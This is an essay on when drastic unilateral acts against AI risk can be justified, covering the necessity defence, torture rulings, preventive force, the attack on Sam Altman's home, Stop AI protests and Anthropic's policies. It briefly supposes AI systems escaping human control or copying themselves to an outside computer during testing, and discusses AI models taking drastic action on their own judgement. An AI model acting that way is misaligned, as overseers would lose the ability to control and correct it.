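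More than two decades later, people still disagree about the Y2K bug, although the evidence was unusually good. Engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and see what failed, and economists could compare countries that had prepared with countries that had not. After a halt to AI training, researchers might be able to test the stopped systems and might even find one that tried to escape. But they could not observe whether its makers would have noticed in time, or whether it would have succeeded. They also could not compare countries if the catastrophe would have reached all of them.

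## What use can judgement after the event rightly have?

Despite these difficulties, courts, parliaments and inquiries have to judge drastic acts afterwards to decide whether to punish the people responsible, who should pay for the damage, and what to do differently next time. They can do this without promising anyone their approval beforehand.

### Breaking the law to prevent something worse

A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns a chair to keep warm. If prosecutors charge her, she can plead necessity, arguing that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm. The details vary between countries, but courts usually ask whether the harm was imminent, whether she had any lawful way to avoid it, and whether it was worse than the damage she did.

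Her defence depends on what she reasonably believed, not on whether she succeeded. It is just as good if she was trying to save a companion who died anyway, or if a rescue team she could not have known about was two minutes away. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, someone who was careless in deciding that a crime was necessary can still be guilty of any offence that requires only carelessness. A thief who broke into the cabin and so happened to escape an avalanche would usually have no defence, just as the gas explosion does not justify the mayor's evacuation.

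A good result did not excuse Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens either. In 1884 the two shipwrecked sailors killed a dying cabin boy and ate him, and a passing ship picked them up four days later. The jury found that they would probably have starved otherwise. The judges still held them guilty of murder, partly because their defence of necessity would have let the person who benefits from a killing decide whether it was necessary. The government then showed mercy by reducing their death sentences to six months in prison, but this did not make the killing permissible.

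A court can also approve of what someone did and still order compensation. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota heard a case about a steamship whose crew had kept it tied to a dock during a storm, causing $500 worth of damage to the dock. The judges agreed that staying had been prudent, but they made the ship's owners pay. Endörfer reaches a similar conclusion about people harmed by reasonable risks.

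These rules let people act in a real emergency but give them a reason to think first about what they could prove to strangers. Anyone who pleads necessity, as members of the protest group Stop AI have sought to do, must rely on the evidence they had at the time.

### Why a defence is not a permit

The Israeli government once tried to use this defence as a source of authority. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel considered the methods of security service interrogators, who shook suspects violently or tied them for hours to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads and loud music playing. One suspect had died after interrogators shook him. Government directives allowed such methods if senior officers approved and lives were at stake.

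The government asked the judges to imagine a suspect who knows where a bomb is about to explode. An interrogator who used force to find it would have a necessity defence, so he would not be committing a crime. The government concluded that it could tell interrogators in advance when to use force. The official reasons in much the same way when she infers that she may act now because she expects to be judged favourably later.

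The judges rejected that step. They were prepared to assume that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity. But they described necessity as an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event, which makes it unsuitable as a basis for general rules. Only parliament could authorise the government to infringe people's rights in this way, because lifting criminal responsibility "does not imply authorization to infringe a human right". The later judgement therefore decides only whether a particular interrogator should be punished. If the threat of trial works as intended, he will use force only when he is sure enough to risk prison.

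They also interpreted the requirement of immediacy to cover some slower dangers. The act must be immediately necessary, but the bomb may be days or even weeks from exploding, provided that the explosion is certain and nothing else can prevent it. The official's 10% chance of a catastrophe falls far short of certainty.

### When the defence becomes a routine

Interrogators will be cautious only if they think they might be punished. Within two months of the ruling, the Israeli attorney general published a list of what he would consider before deciding not to prosecute. It included how serious and concrete the danger was, whether there were alternatives, what the interrogator understood at the time, and who had approved the act. The security service then wrote classified guidelines on how interrogators should consult their superiors during an interrogation.

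The Supreme Court of Israel upheld these arrangements in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018). Firas Tbeish, whom the service had suspected of hiding weapons for Hamas, said that interrogators had beaten him and held him in painful positions in 2012. The interrogators admitted using "special means" but denied most of what he described. The judges accepted an official finding that he had not been tortured, and saw no reason to overturn the decision not to open a criminal investigation. They thought a trial would be pointless if prosecutors were already convinced that the defence applied.

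*Revise Your Syllabi* (2019), an article on the case, argues that the judges in effect authorised what the court prohibited in 1999. It calls the arrangement a "necessity procedure", a phrase Mann and Shatz had used in *The Necessity Procedure* (2010). They argued that the 1999 ruling may have reduced torture for a while but mainly strengthened impunity, and that victims almost never received compensation. Mann and Shatz were not neutral, as they had assisted the lawyer for one of the groups that brought the 1999 case. The government says that interrogators rely on the defence in only a tiny percentage of cases. Even so, an interrogator who can consult his superiors under approved guidelines and does not expect a trial has something close to permission.

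Results also seem to have influenced the judgement of Tbeish's interrogation. In 2012 a military court declined to call the methods unlawful, partly because the suspicions against him were serious and the interrogation had led to hidden weapons. The weapons were some evidence that the interrogators had been right to suspect him. But if interrogators learn that finding something will help them defend their methods afterwards, they have a reason to use those methods in the hope of finding it.

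Parliament could have settled the matter openly. After the 1999 ruling, according to the legal publication Lawfare, it passed a law on the security service's powers but left out a provision on interrogation methods that was in earlier drafts.

### Admitting it and letting the public decide

In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) worried that if judges stretch the law to fit an emergency, it will stay stretched afterwards. He would keep the law as it is. Under his proposal, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a disaster may have to break the law, but must then admit it openly and let the public judge.

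The public can ratify the act directly or through its representatives, for example by pardoning the official, passing a law to protect her from lawsuits, or re-electing her. It can also prosecute her, sue her or vote her out. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln expanded the army and suspended the right to challenge detention in court without waiting for Congress, then told Congress what he had done and asked it to ratify his actions. Congress approved his military measures within weeks but did not pass a law on detention until 1863.

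Gross wants officials to be unsure what the public will decide. Unlike secret guidelines, the risk of losing her career and freedom gives an official reason to obey the law unless she thinks the danger justifies taking that risk, and to prepare an explanation that people outside her office will accept.

Ratification is vindication only in the sense of later approval, and the people giving it are subject to hindsight and outcome bias. A frightened majority may also quickly forgive an act that harmed a minority it dislikes, which is a serious worry in cases like interrogation. If an act affects several countries, voters in one cannot forgive it on behalf of the others. The official's voters could pardon her for closing their own laboratories, but not for provoking a race that endangered everyone else.

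### Making the case before acting

The necessity defence is also poorly suited to dangers that are serious but not imminent. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, think military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent can be justified, but only within institutions that hold both its supporters and its opponents to account.

Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force first signs a contract with a varied group of other states. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body review the action afterwards. If the Council blocks the action, the state can make its case to a coalition of democracies, which would hold its own reviews. The reviewers check whether the state's earlier claims were accurate and its use of force proportionate. If the action proves unjustified, the state faces penalties,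 which could include paying compensation and losing much of its say in running any territory it occupies. If it proves justified, the states that opposed it can be penalised instead.

Buchanan and Keohane anticipate that a powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. They suggest holding some of its assets in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. To stop a permanent member from vetoing a report on its own conduct, the Security Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, since those cannot be vetoed.

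This gives governments a reason not to exaggerate a threat, and gives their opponents a reason not to dismiss one carelessly. It also produces a record that others can learn from. A fair review has to ask both whether the threat was real and whether the government had good reason to believe it was, because a government can make an honest and careful mistake, or be right by luck. Nine months after the invasion of Iraq began, Buchanan and Keohane wrote that the United States had arguably shown neither that the weapons existed nor that it had had good reason to believe they did.

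Nobody has set up such a scheme, and the strongest states have little reason to join one. Lee (2005), in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, also disputed the moral argument behind it. For AI, the reviewers could check some claims much more easily than others. They could look at the records if the official said that a system had copied itself to an outside computer during testing. But if she said that it would have caused a catastrophe by June, they would face the usual problem of judging a disaster that did not happen.

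### Right and still guilty

The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks a person may have to answer for even a correct decision. In a 1973 essay on the problem of dirty hands, he imagined a leader whose forces have captured a rebel. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, and they will go off within a day. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order but is still guilty of a moral crime.

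Many philosophers find this contradictory. They would say that if the order was right, the leader may feel regret, as Williams's lorry driver does, but has no reason to feel guilty. Walzer replies that we want leaders who feel guilty, because one who felt nothing would give the order too easily next time. His view also explains why the tortured man still has a complaint after everyone else has accepted the decision, as do the people harmed by Williams's politicians.

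On this view, a later judgement can punish a person for an act that was right, to show that the rule they broke still holds. Walzer was drawn to a play by Albert Camus in which Russian revolutionaries kill an official and accept that they must hang for it. But he noted that usually nobody punishes a politician who does wrong for the public good. In a later book, he suggested that Britain found a partial substitute for punishment after the Second World War, when it honoured Arthur Harris, who had directed the bombing of German cities, less than it honoured other commanders.

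If Walzer is right, the official should expect to owe something to the people her halt harms, even if it saves them. That would give her a reason to look harder for an alternative, which is useful whether or not one accepts his idea of guilt.

### Does hope of a pardon encourage the wrong people?

Any chance of forgiveness may embolden people who are too sure of themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country pardons everyone whose illegal act turns out well and imprisons the rest for 20 years. Someone who gives herself a 95% chance of success expects to spend

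0.05 × 20 = 1 year

in prison, while a more cautious person who puts the chance at 50% expects to spend 10 years there. The threat is ten times as strong for the cautious person. Since the person most confident about an act is often the one who has most overestimated it, a pardon that depends on success deters the wrong people.

Judging people by the evidence they had would help, because a lucky result would no longer excuse them. But overconfident people will probably expect to pass that test too. A fixed penalty, such as two years in prison whatever happens, would be equally severe for overconfident people and those with sound judgement. It would also discourage people who ought to act, and few of us would want to imprison the engineer who evacuated the valley below a dangerous dam.

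No penalty is likely to deter a person who thinks everyone is about to die. Twenty years in prison would seem minor to her compared with saving the world, and she may not expect to live that long if she does nothing. This problem has no easy remedy, so other people need some way to check her reasoning before she acts.

### Losses that nobody can repay

Penalties also stop working when the possible harm is larger than anything the person responsible could lose. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is

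0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

An actor that can pay for only a hundredth of the damage it may cause has to consider only that hundredth. The economist Steven Shavell argued in the 1980s that this is a reason to regulate such risks in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. Escrow does not solve the problem, because nobody owns enough to set aside. If the harm is extinction, nobody will be left to hold a trial, receive compensation or learn from the mistake.

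This objection succeeds against anyone who relies on later judgement alone. Later judgement is still useful, since most drastic acts, including most halts, would leave people alive to hold someone responsible. But the larger and less reversible the possible loss, the more of the checking has to happen before anyone acts.

### What to require before someone acts alone

Together, the necessity defence, Gross, and Buchanan and Keohane suggest five conditions for acting without permission, none of which requires knowing how the act will turn out.

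1. The evidence would convince a reasonable outsider that the danger is serious and that the act would reduce it.
2. No lawful or less drastic step would work in time.
3. The act is likely to do less harm than it prevents, and goes no further than necessary.
4. The person openly explains what they are doing and why, beforehand if there is time.
5. Somebody independent can review the act, punish the person and order compensation.

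The official's order is lawful, so she does not need a necessity defence, but she still imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Her evidence has not convinced most of her colleagues, and she also has to show that a halt in one country would help. She has not yet tried to negotiate a joint slowdown. If only one or two of the systems worry her, stopping all large training for six months goes further than necessary. She can meet the fourth condition by publishing her reasons, but she cannot yet meet the fifth, because no court will review the order until it has expired.

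She could change much of this before signing. The order could cover only the systems she fears and lapse after thirty days unless parliament renewed it. She could appoint independent reviewers, give them her evidence and her colleagues' objections, and set aside money for people the halt harms. The reviewers could then end a needless halt within weeks, but they could not undo any lead a foreign laboratory had gained in that time.

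## Does a risk of extinction permit individuals to break the law or use violence?

The official at least has a legal power to use. Most people who fear that AI will kill everyone have none, and critics sometimes ask why they don't use force if they really believe this. The critics may mean that these people are insincere, since most of them only write essays and lobby politicians, or that their belief is dangerous, because anyone who took it seriously would turn to violence.

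A crude calculation that seems to support the critics depends on a guess about whether a crime would lower or raise the risk of extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so lowering the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and almost any crime could look worthwhile by that standard. But nobody can tell an act that lowers the risk by that much from one that raises it by the same amount, which would cause 8,000 deaths in expectation as well as harming its immediate victims.

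Some critics treat the belief that AI poses a risk of extinction as false because someone might use it to argue for violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after an attack on the head of an AI company, Yudkowsky calls this reasoning deranged, since the possible misuse of a belief does not affect whether it is true. He also denies that the belief leads to violence, because he thinks violence could not prevent extinction.

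### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, who they say also threatened to burn down the company's headquarters and kill everyone inside. They allege that he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of their executives, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that, according to the criminal complaint, the suspect had described committing a crime himself as a way to show he was sincere.

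He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. In July 2026 a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged crime and was receiving treatment. If the lawyer is right, the case is weak evidence of what fear of extinction leads mentally well people to do.

Yudkowsky wrote that the leaders of the movement against superintelligence were all begging their supporters not to be violent. A commenter had heard that two protest groups, Stop AI and PauseAI, had explicitly rejected a man's open interest in violence.

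### Would violence reduce the risk?

Yudkowsky argues that no single person or company is essential to AI development. If the head of a leading laboratory tried to close it, the owners would appoint someone else. If the owners closed it, the researchers would move to other companies, and rivals would buy the chips the laboratory would have bought. If one researcher never made a discovery, another would make it a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research would therefore only delay the same result slightly, not save 5% of humanity.

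Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however certain the parent was of the diagnosis. One commenter objects that the attacker probably saw Altman as part of the cause, while nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. The commenter suggests a father who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from coming back. This comparison is fairer to the attacker but still supports Yudkowsky, because killing smokers would not help the daughter, even though smokers have some connection with cancer in general.

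The argument is incomplete, because a short delay could be valuable if governments were about to agree on a treaty. Someone might also hope to frighten others out of the industry. Whether violence would help therefore depends partly on its effect on the chances of a treaty and on how easily companies can replace people.

Yudkowsky's argument does answer the charge that people who warn of extinction but reject violence are insincere. He points out that in 1945 many people feared that nuclear weapons would spread and that countries would eventually use them. These people worked for an international system to limit the weapons' spread. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, since that would have left every country's reasons for wanting a bomb unchanged.

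### What violence does to lawful campaigns

Yudkowsky says statistics show that non-violent movements achieve their aims more often, especially in countries with working police forces, because violent ones lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But those campaigns aimed to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, so the figures are only indirect evidence about an attack on a company executive.

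Commenters on the essay disagree about the evidence on whether violent protest works. One who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence makes things worse. Another replied that successful violent movements tend to hide or excuse what they did, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish a finding that violence works. He mentioned former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, who now hold university posts. Others answered that these careers do not show that the bombings advanced the group's aims.

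Yudkowsky also notes that some people who want faster AI development have taunted their opponents for not being violent. He thinks they would be afraid of violence if they expected it to slow AI down. This is at best weak evidence that it wouldn't, because some of them may only want to make their opponents look insincere. Still, a campaign for an international treaty needs the trust of governments and voters, and it is hard to see how an attack on someone's home could win that trust.

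These arguments are all about consequences, and some readers worried that they made murder sound acceptable if it worked. Yudkowsky has denied holding that view. In a 2008 essay he argued that human minds are prone to invent noble reasons for harmful acts, so people who conclude that they must do something terrible for the greater good should distrust their reasoning.

### Rules to keep even when breaking them seems better

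Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, discusses people who try to do as much good as they can but refuse to break certain rules, even when breaking them seems likely to have better results. He calls these rules deontological bars, after the kind of ethics that treats some acts as wrong regardless of their consequences. One forbids assassinating elected leaders. A bad leader's policies can kill thousands of people, but every leader has at least one opponent with a gun who thinks that leader's policies are doing so. Without the rule, he argues, leaders would face constant attempts on their lives, and the country would either collapse or become a security state.

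Alexander gives two reasons for obeying the rule. First, a would-be assassin is probably wrong about what would follow. The second reason applies even to a brilliant forecaster who correctly foresees that a better leader would take over peacefully. Far more people believe they have this gift than have it, so she should suspect that she is deceiving herself. Even if she is not, an exception for brilliant forecasters would in practice apply to everyone who thinks they are one. Williams had the same difficulty when he looked for a rule that would let Gauguin leave his family without also excusing the self-deluded.

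Alexander admits he does not know where such rules come from. He first considers the idea that people should act only as they could want everyone to act. This forbids assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did. Yet doing so alone would be disastrous for Ukraine. He then tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This lets Ukraine keep its army, but it also seems to let him mislead his readers for a good cause, because no working norm prevents mild misinformation online.

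His best attempt, which combines the two, is that people should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that keeping it would mean losing to opponents who ignore it. He isn't satisfied with this either. If bloggers who mislead their readers took 10% of his subscribers, he would not count that as losing, but he cannot say what percentage would count. The rule also seems to permit becoming a concentration camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than the others.

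His doubts matter less for violence than for those cases, because all three versions forbid assassination in a country where it is rare. But someone could argue for an exception because AI companies have already broken the norm by endangering everyone. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher, as saying at a Stop AI press conference that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for direct but non-violent action. A listener who took the image literally might think of self-defence, but that normally justifies force only if it would stop the attack. If Yudkowsky is right, injuring an executive or a researcher would not stop anything. The companies are also not using violence against their critics, so critics who stay peaceful are not like a country that disarms in front of an invader.

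### Predictable law and private force

Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would confine the specialised chips needed for large AI systems to a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and he accepts that governments might have to use force to uphold it. He thinks this differs in kind from private violence because people can predict lawful force and avoid it. Under his treaty, Altman would be safe as long as he did not try to build superintelligence. But if private attackers choose the targets, nobody in the industry can know what would keep them safe. Yudkowsky grants that laws can be terribly unjust, but says that being able to learn the rules still matters to people.

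One commenter agrees that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but doubts that this distinction matches the one between states and everyone else. The commenter considers the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the 1640s legitimate because it upheld norms that the king was violating. States can also be capricious, and people with no lawful remedy will try to defend themselves. Others discuss the American revolutionaries, who were fighting in April 1775, more than a year before they declared independence. One replies that political violence is useful only where people have no alternative such as elections.

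These examples suggest that force can be legitimate without a government behind it. They do not do much to justify a lone attacker, because Parliament and the Continental Congress were assemblies that argued their case in public and could tell people which rules to follow. Opponents of AI companies still have lawful options. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, said in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these dangers and are often very concerned. It is too early to say that a legislature has refused to act if most of its members have not heard the argument.

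### If the danger turns out to be real

Suppose investigators later prove that one of the systems in training would have escaped human control. A person who had attacked an AI company would have been right about the danger, but most of the arguments against the attack would still hold. Other developers would still have carried on. The damage to lawful campaigns would look worse, because there really was a catastrophe for them to prevent. Only the argument that the attacker had probably misjudged the situation would weaken, and only in part, since the attacker could still have been wrong about what would reduce the danger.

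The attacker would need proof that the violence had prevented the catastrophe to answer the other arguments about consequences. Such proof would be very hard to find, for the same reason that six quiet months could not show that the official's halt had worked. Alexander's second reason would apply even then, because it assumes that the forecaster is right. The victims would also still have their complaint, as Gauguin's family did.

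### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Some critics describe warnings about AI as "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence likely even though nobody can predict who will commit it. Their concern is understandable, because if a speaker persuades thousands of people that a few companies are about to kill their children, one listener may turn to violence. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities believed came from a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. He has since said that he is no longer part of the group.

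Yudkowsky replies that leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, and do, but that mental illness is so common that no movement can prevent every violent act. He argues that if people had to keep quiet about any danger that might provoke somebody, society could not discuss its most serious problems. He mentions Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser, to show how much would go undiscussed. He accepts that society has reason to penalise movements that seem to benefit from violence, since otherwise their leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. But he thinks society should also blame people who taunt others into violence, though he acknowledges that many supporters of faster AI development object to the taunts.

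Both sides have a point, because a warning can be true and important and still make violence somewhat more likely. We cannot tell from a few incidents how large this effect is, especially when one of the people involved may have been psychotic. Speakers can reduce it somewhat by explaining why violence would not help, and by not suggesting that particular people are murderers or that no lawful remedy is left. Alexander notes that organisers who try to create a peaceful movement have limited control over who joins, and spend an inordinate amount of effort keeping violent people out. This is a drawback of mass campaigns, but keeping violent people out is also one of the most useful things their organisers can do.

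### Breaking the law without violence

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher and member of Stop AI, told reporters in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she said, and asked what they would do. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, she and other members had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters that February by chaining and locking the front door and sitting down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain.

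Before he locked the door, another member, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives. Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use the necessity defence at her trial and summoned Altman to testify, but a judge cancelled the summons in December. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about AI, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury found her guilty on all four charges, including trespassing with intent to interfere with a business and refusing to disperse.

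Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one of the four charges, interfering with a business, because of what her lawyer called First Amendment issues. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence in August, and Democracy Now! reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting AI development.

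ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, reported that her fears had not convinced the jury that she was justified in breaking the law. A guilty verdict does not by itself reveal whether the judge let the jurors consider necessity, and in California a planned protest is a poor fit for that defence. Duane Morris's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes a ruling against an activist who had relied on it. According to a summary on animallaw.info, the judges held that the defence was unavailable because he had planned his actions in advance instead of responding to an imminent emergency.

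The same judges said that the activist should have been allowed to argue that he honestly but mistakenly believed necessity made his actions lawful. If he did believe this, he might have lacked the intent required for two of the charges, including trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, the offence of which the jury also convicted Kaufmyn. A law professor and a former prosecutor had advised him that his plan was legal, which was some evidence of good faith. An honest belief can therefore reduce someone's legal guilt without making the act lawful, much as the official's sincerity might excuse her without entitling her to sign.

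The blockade was also unlikely to prevent a catastrophe directly. It took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, so it can hardly have delayed any research. It makes more sense as civil disobedience, which John Rawls described as breaking the law publicly and non-violently to change the law or government policy, while accepting the legal consequences. Like Lincoln, though on a far smaller scale, the protesters broke the law openly and left others to judge their actions. They readily admitted what they had done, and Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was willing to accept her punishment.

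Civil disobedience of this kind is much easier to justify than violence because it does little harm if the protesters are wrong. If Kaufmyn is wrong about AI, OpenAI lost the use of a door for part of a weekend. The company still had a legitimate complaint, and a blockade that kept hundreds of people from their work for weeks would have needed a much stronger justification. It is unclear how much the protest achieved. Reichstadter said that the group's blockades had drawn attention around the world, but when the group announced the trial, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came to its press conference. Kaufmyn has since focused on the city's legislators because, she said, "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

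### The same rule for AI models

Anthropic applies a similar rule to its own AI models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for training its Claude models, in which it asks them not to undermine human oversight during the present period of AI development. A model may object or refuse to help if something seems seriously wrong, but it should not take drastic action on its own. Anthropic's reasons resemble the arguments based on the unilateralist's curse and those against private violence. A model often has little information about the wider situation, may be unable to check what it has been told or consult anyone, and may be the target of a deception designed to make it intervene. Plausible reasoning can also lead it to a harmful conclusion, and because many copies of a model run at once, they can all make the same mistake. Anthropic accepts that a model following this rule might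 hold back when acting alone would have been good. It thinks this caution is justified as long as people cannot reliably check an AI system's motives and reasoning.

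## Can AI companies or governments justify acting alone?

Anthropic asks its models not to take drastic action on their own judgement. Its founders did take such action when they set out to build advanced AI, which they thought might be extremely dangerous, without the agreement of the people it might endanger. Other companies and governments have made or considered equally large choices, with far greater means than the protesters outside OpenAI and often without breaking any law.

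### Building dangerous AI to keep it out of worse hands

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. He therefore thinks a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety methods so that rivals can copy them. When recruits choose it because of a safety practice, they tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. He argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

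Bernard Williams, who invented the Gauguin case, also described a chemist called George who faces a similar choice. George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, someone else will do it with more enthusiasm. Going by the consequences alone, George should take the job. Williams thought this answer was too quick because it ignores the difference between what George does himself and what he fails to stop others from doing. Unlike George, who would fill an existing post, Anthropic's founders added a new competitor.

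There is some evidence that Anthropic's example has influenced other companies and governments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, as the company noted when it revised the policy (Anthropic, 2026), and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Nobody knows how much of this would have happened anyway.

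Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with part of this. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, though he believed it was trying its best. His estimate covers AI from every developer, so it doesn't measure the risk that Anthropic adds.

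The added risk is what matters for the bet, and it could be positive or negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% if the careful company did not exist. Its research and example take off 6 percentage points, its own models add 2, and the faster race it causes adds 3:

20 − 6 + 2 + 3 = 19%.

The company has made the world slightly safer. If the faster race adds 5 points instead of 3, the total is 21% and the company has made things worse. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, towards superintelligence and towards better safety practices. He thinks even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate, which makes this a poor exchange, especially since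 Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

Founders also have a reason to distrust their own estimates. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to build advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build it more carefully. Anyone who thinks they would be safer than the existing companies can start another one, so the companies that exist will tend to be those whose founders were most confident of this. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Each new company also makes the race harder to slow down.

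Amodei also appeals to vindication. After admitting to many mistakes, he writes that "in my view our track record validates the overall strategy", and mentions revenue and commercial advantage that Anthropic gave up for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, and the spread of safety frameworks is evidence of influence, but neither is strong evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Nor are six years without one. If the bet fails in the way Hubinger fears, there will be no track record to consult. Amodei does say that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That test is better because it applies before the outcome is known, but Anthropic would be judging its own case.

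### How far must the benefits exceed the risks?

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned in 2024, proposed stricter tests in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He argued that people making high-risk decisions should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. He also argued that anyone who joins a race should keep checking how close the rivals really are, seriously try the alternatives, and have a way to leave the race.

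Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb, and left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building one. Most of his colleagues stayed, although many had joined for the same reason.

The word "overwhelming" is open to dispute. On a plain expected value test, any surplus of benefits over harms is enough, so a company that expects benefits of 30 and harms of 20 may proceed. But people who want to act tend to overestimate the benefits. If the company's estimate of the benefits is twice the true figure, the net benefit is actually 15 − 20 = −5. Requiring expected benefits to be at least double the expected harms would have blocked the project, because 30 is less than 40. Such a margin also gives some weight to the fact that the people at risk have not agreed.

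A defender of Anthropic's bet can answer that the margin assumes a safe alternative. If the company stays out and a careless rival builds the same system, people face the risk anyway, and demanding overwhelming evidence before entering would favour whoever ignores the rule. This is a fair reply when the rival really is close and worse, which is why Saunders asks for accurate information about both. But it does not show how much risk the newcomer may add. Like Williams's trustee, the company would still lack the authority to take the risk on everyone's behalf, so Saunders's principle about authority matters even if the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

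### Stopping alone

Anthropic once promised to stop training or deploying models in some circumstances, whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, replaced this commitment with a list of things Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do and a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

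The main reason Anthropic gave was that risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said in its announcement that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to provide some safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep out the most capable state hackers.

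The remaining part of the promise appears in an appendix on competitors and covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own precautions are worse. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless rivals, which may well be the most dangerous situation.

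The company softened this slightly in April 2026, in a change it called mostly a clarification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Outsiders can hardly check whether a company has done this, though they can check whether it has paused.

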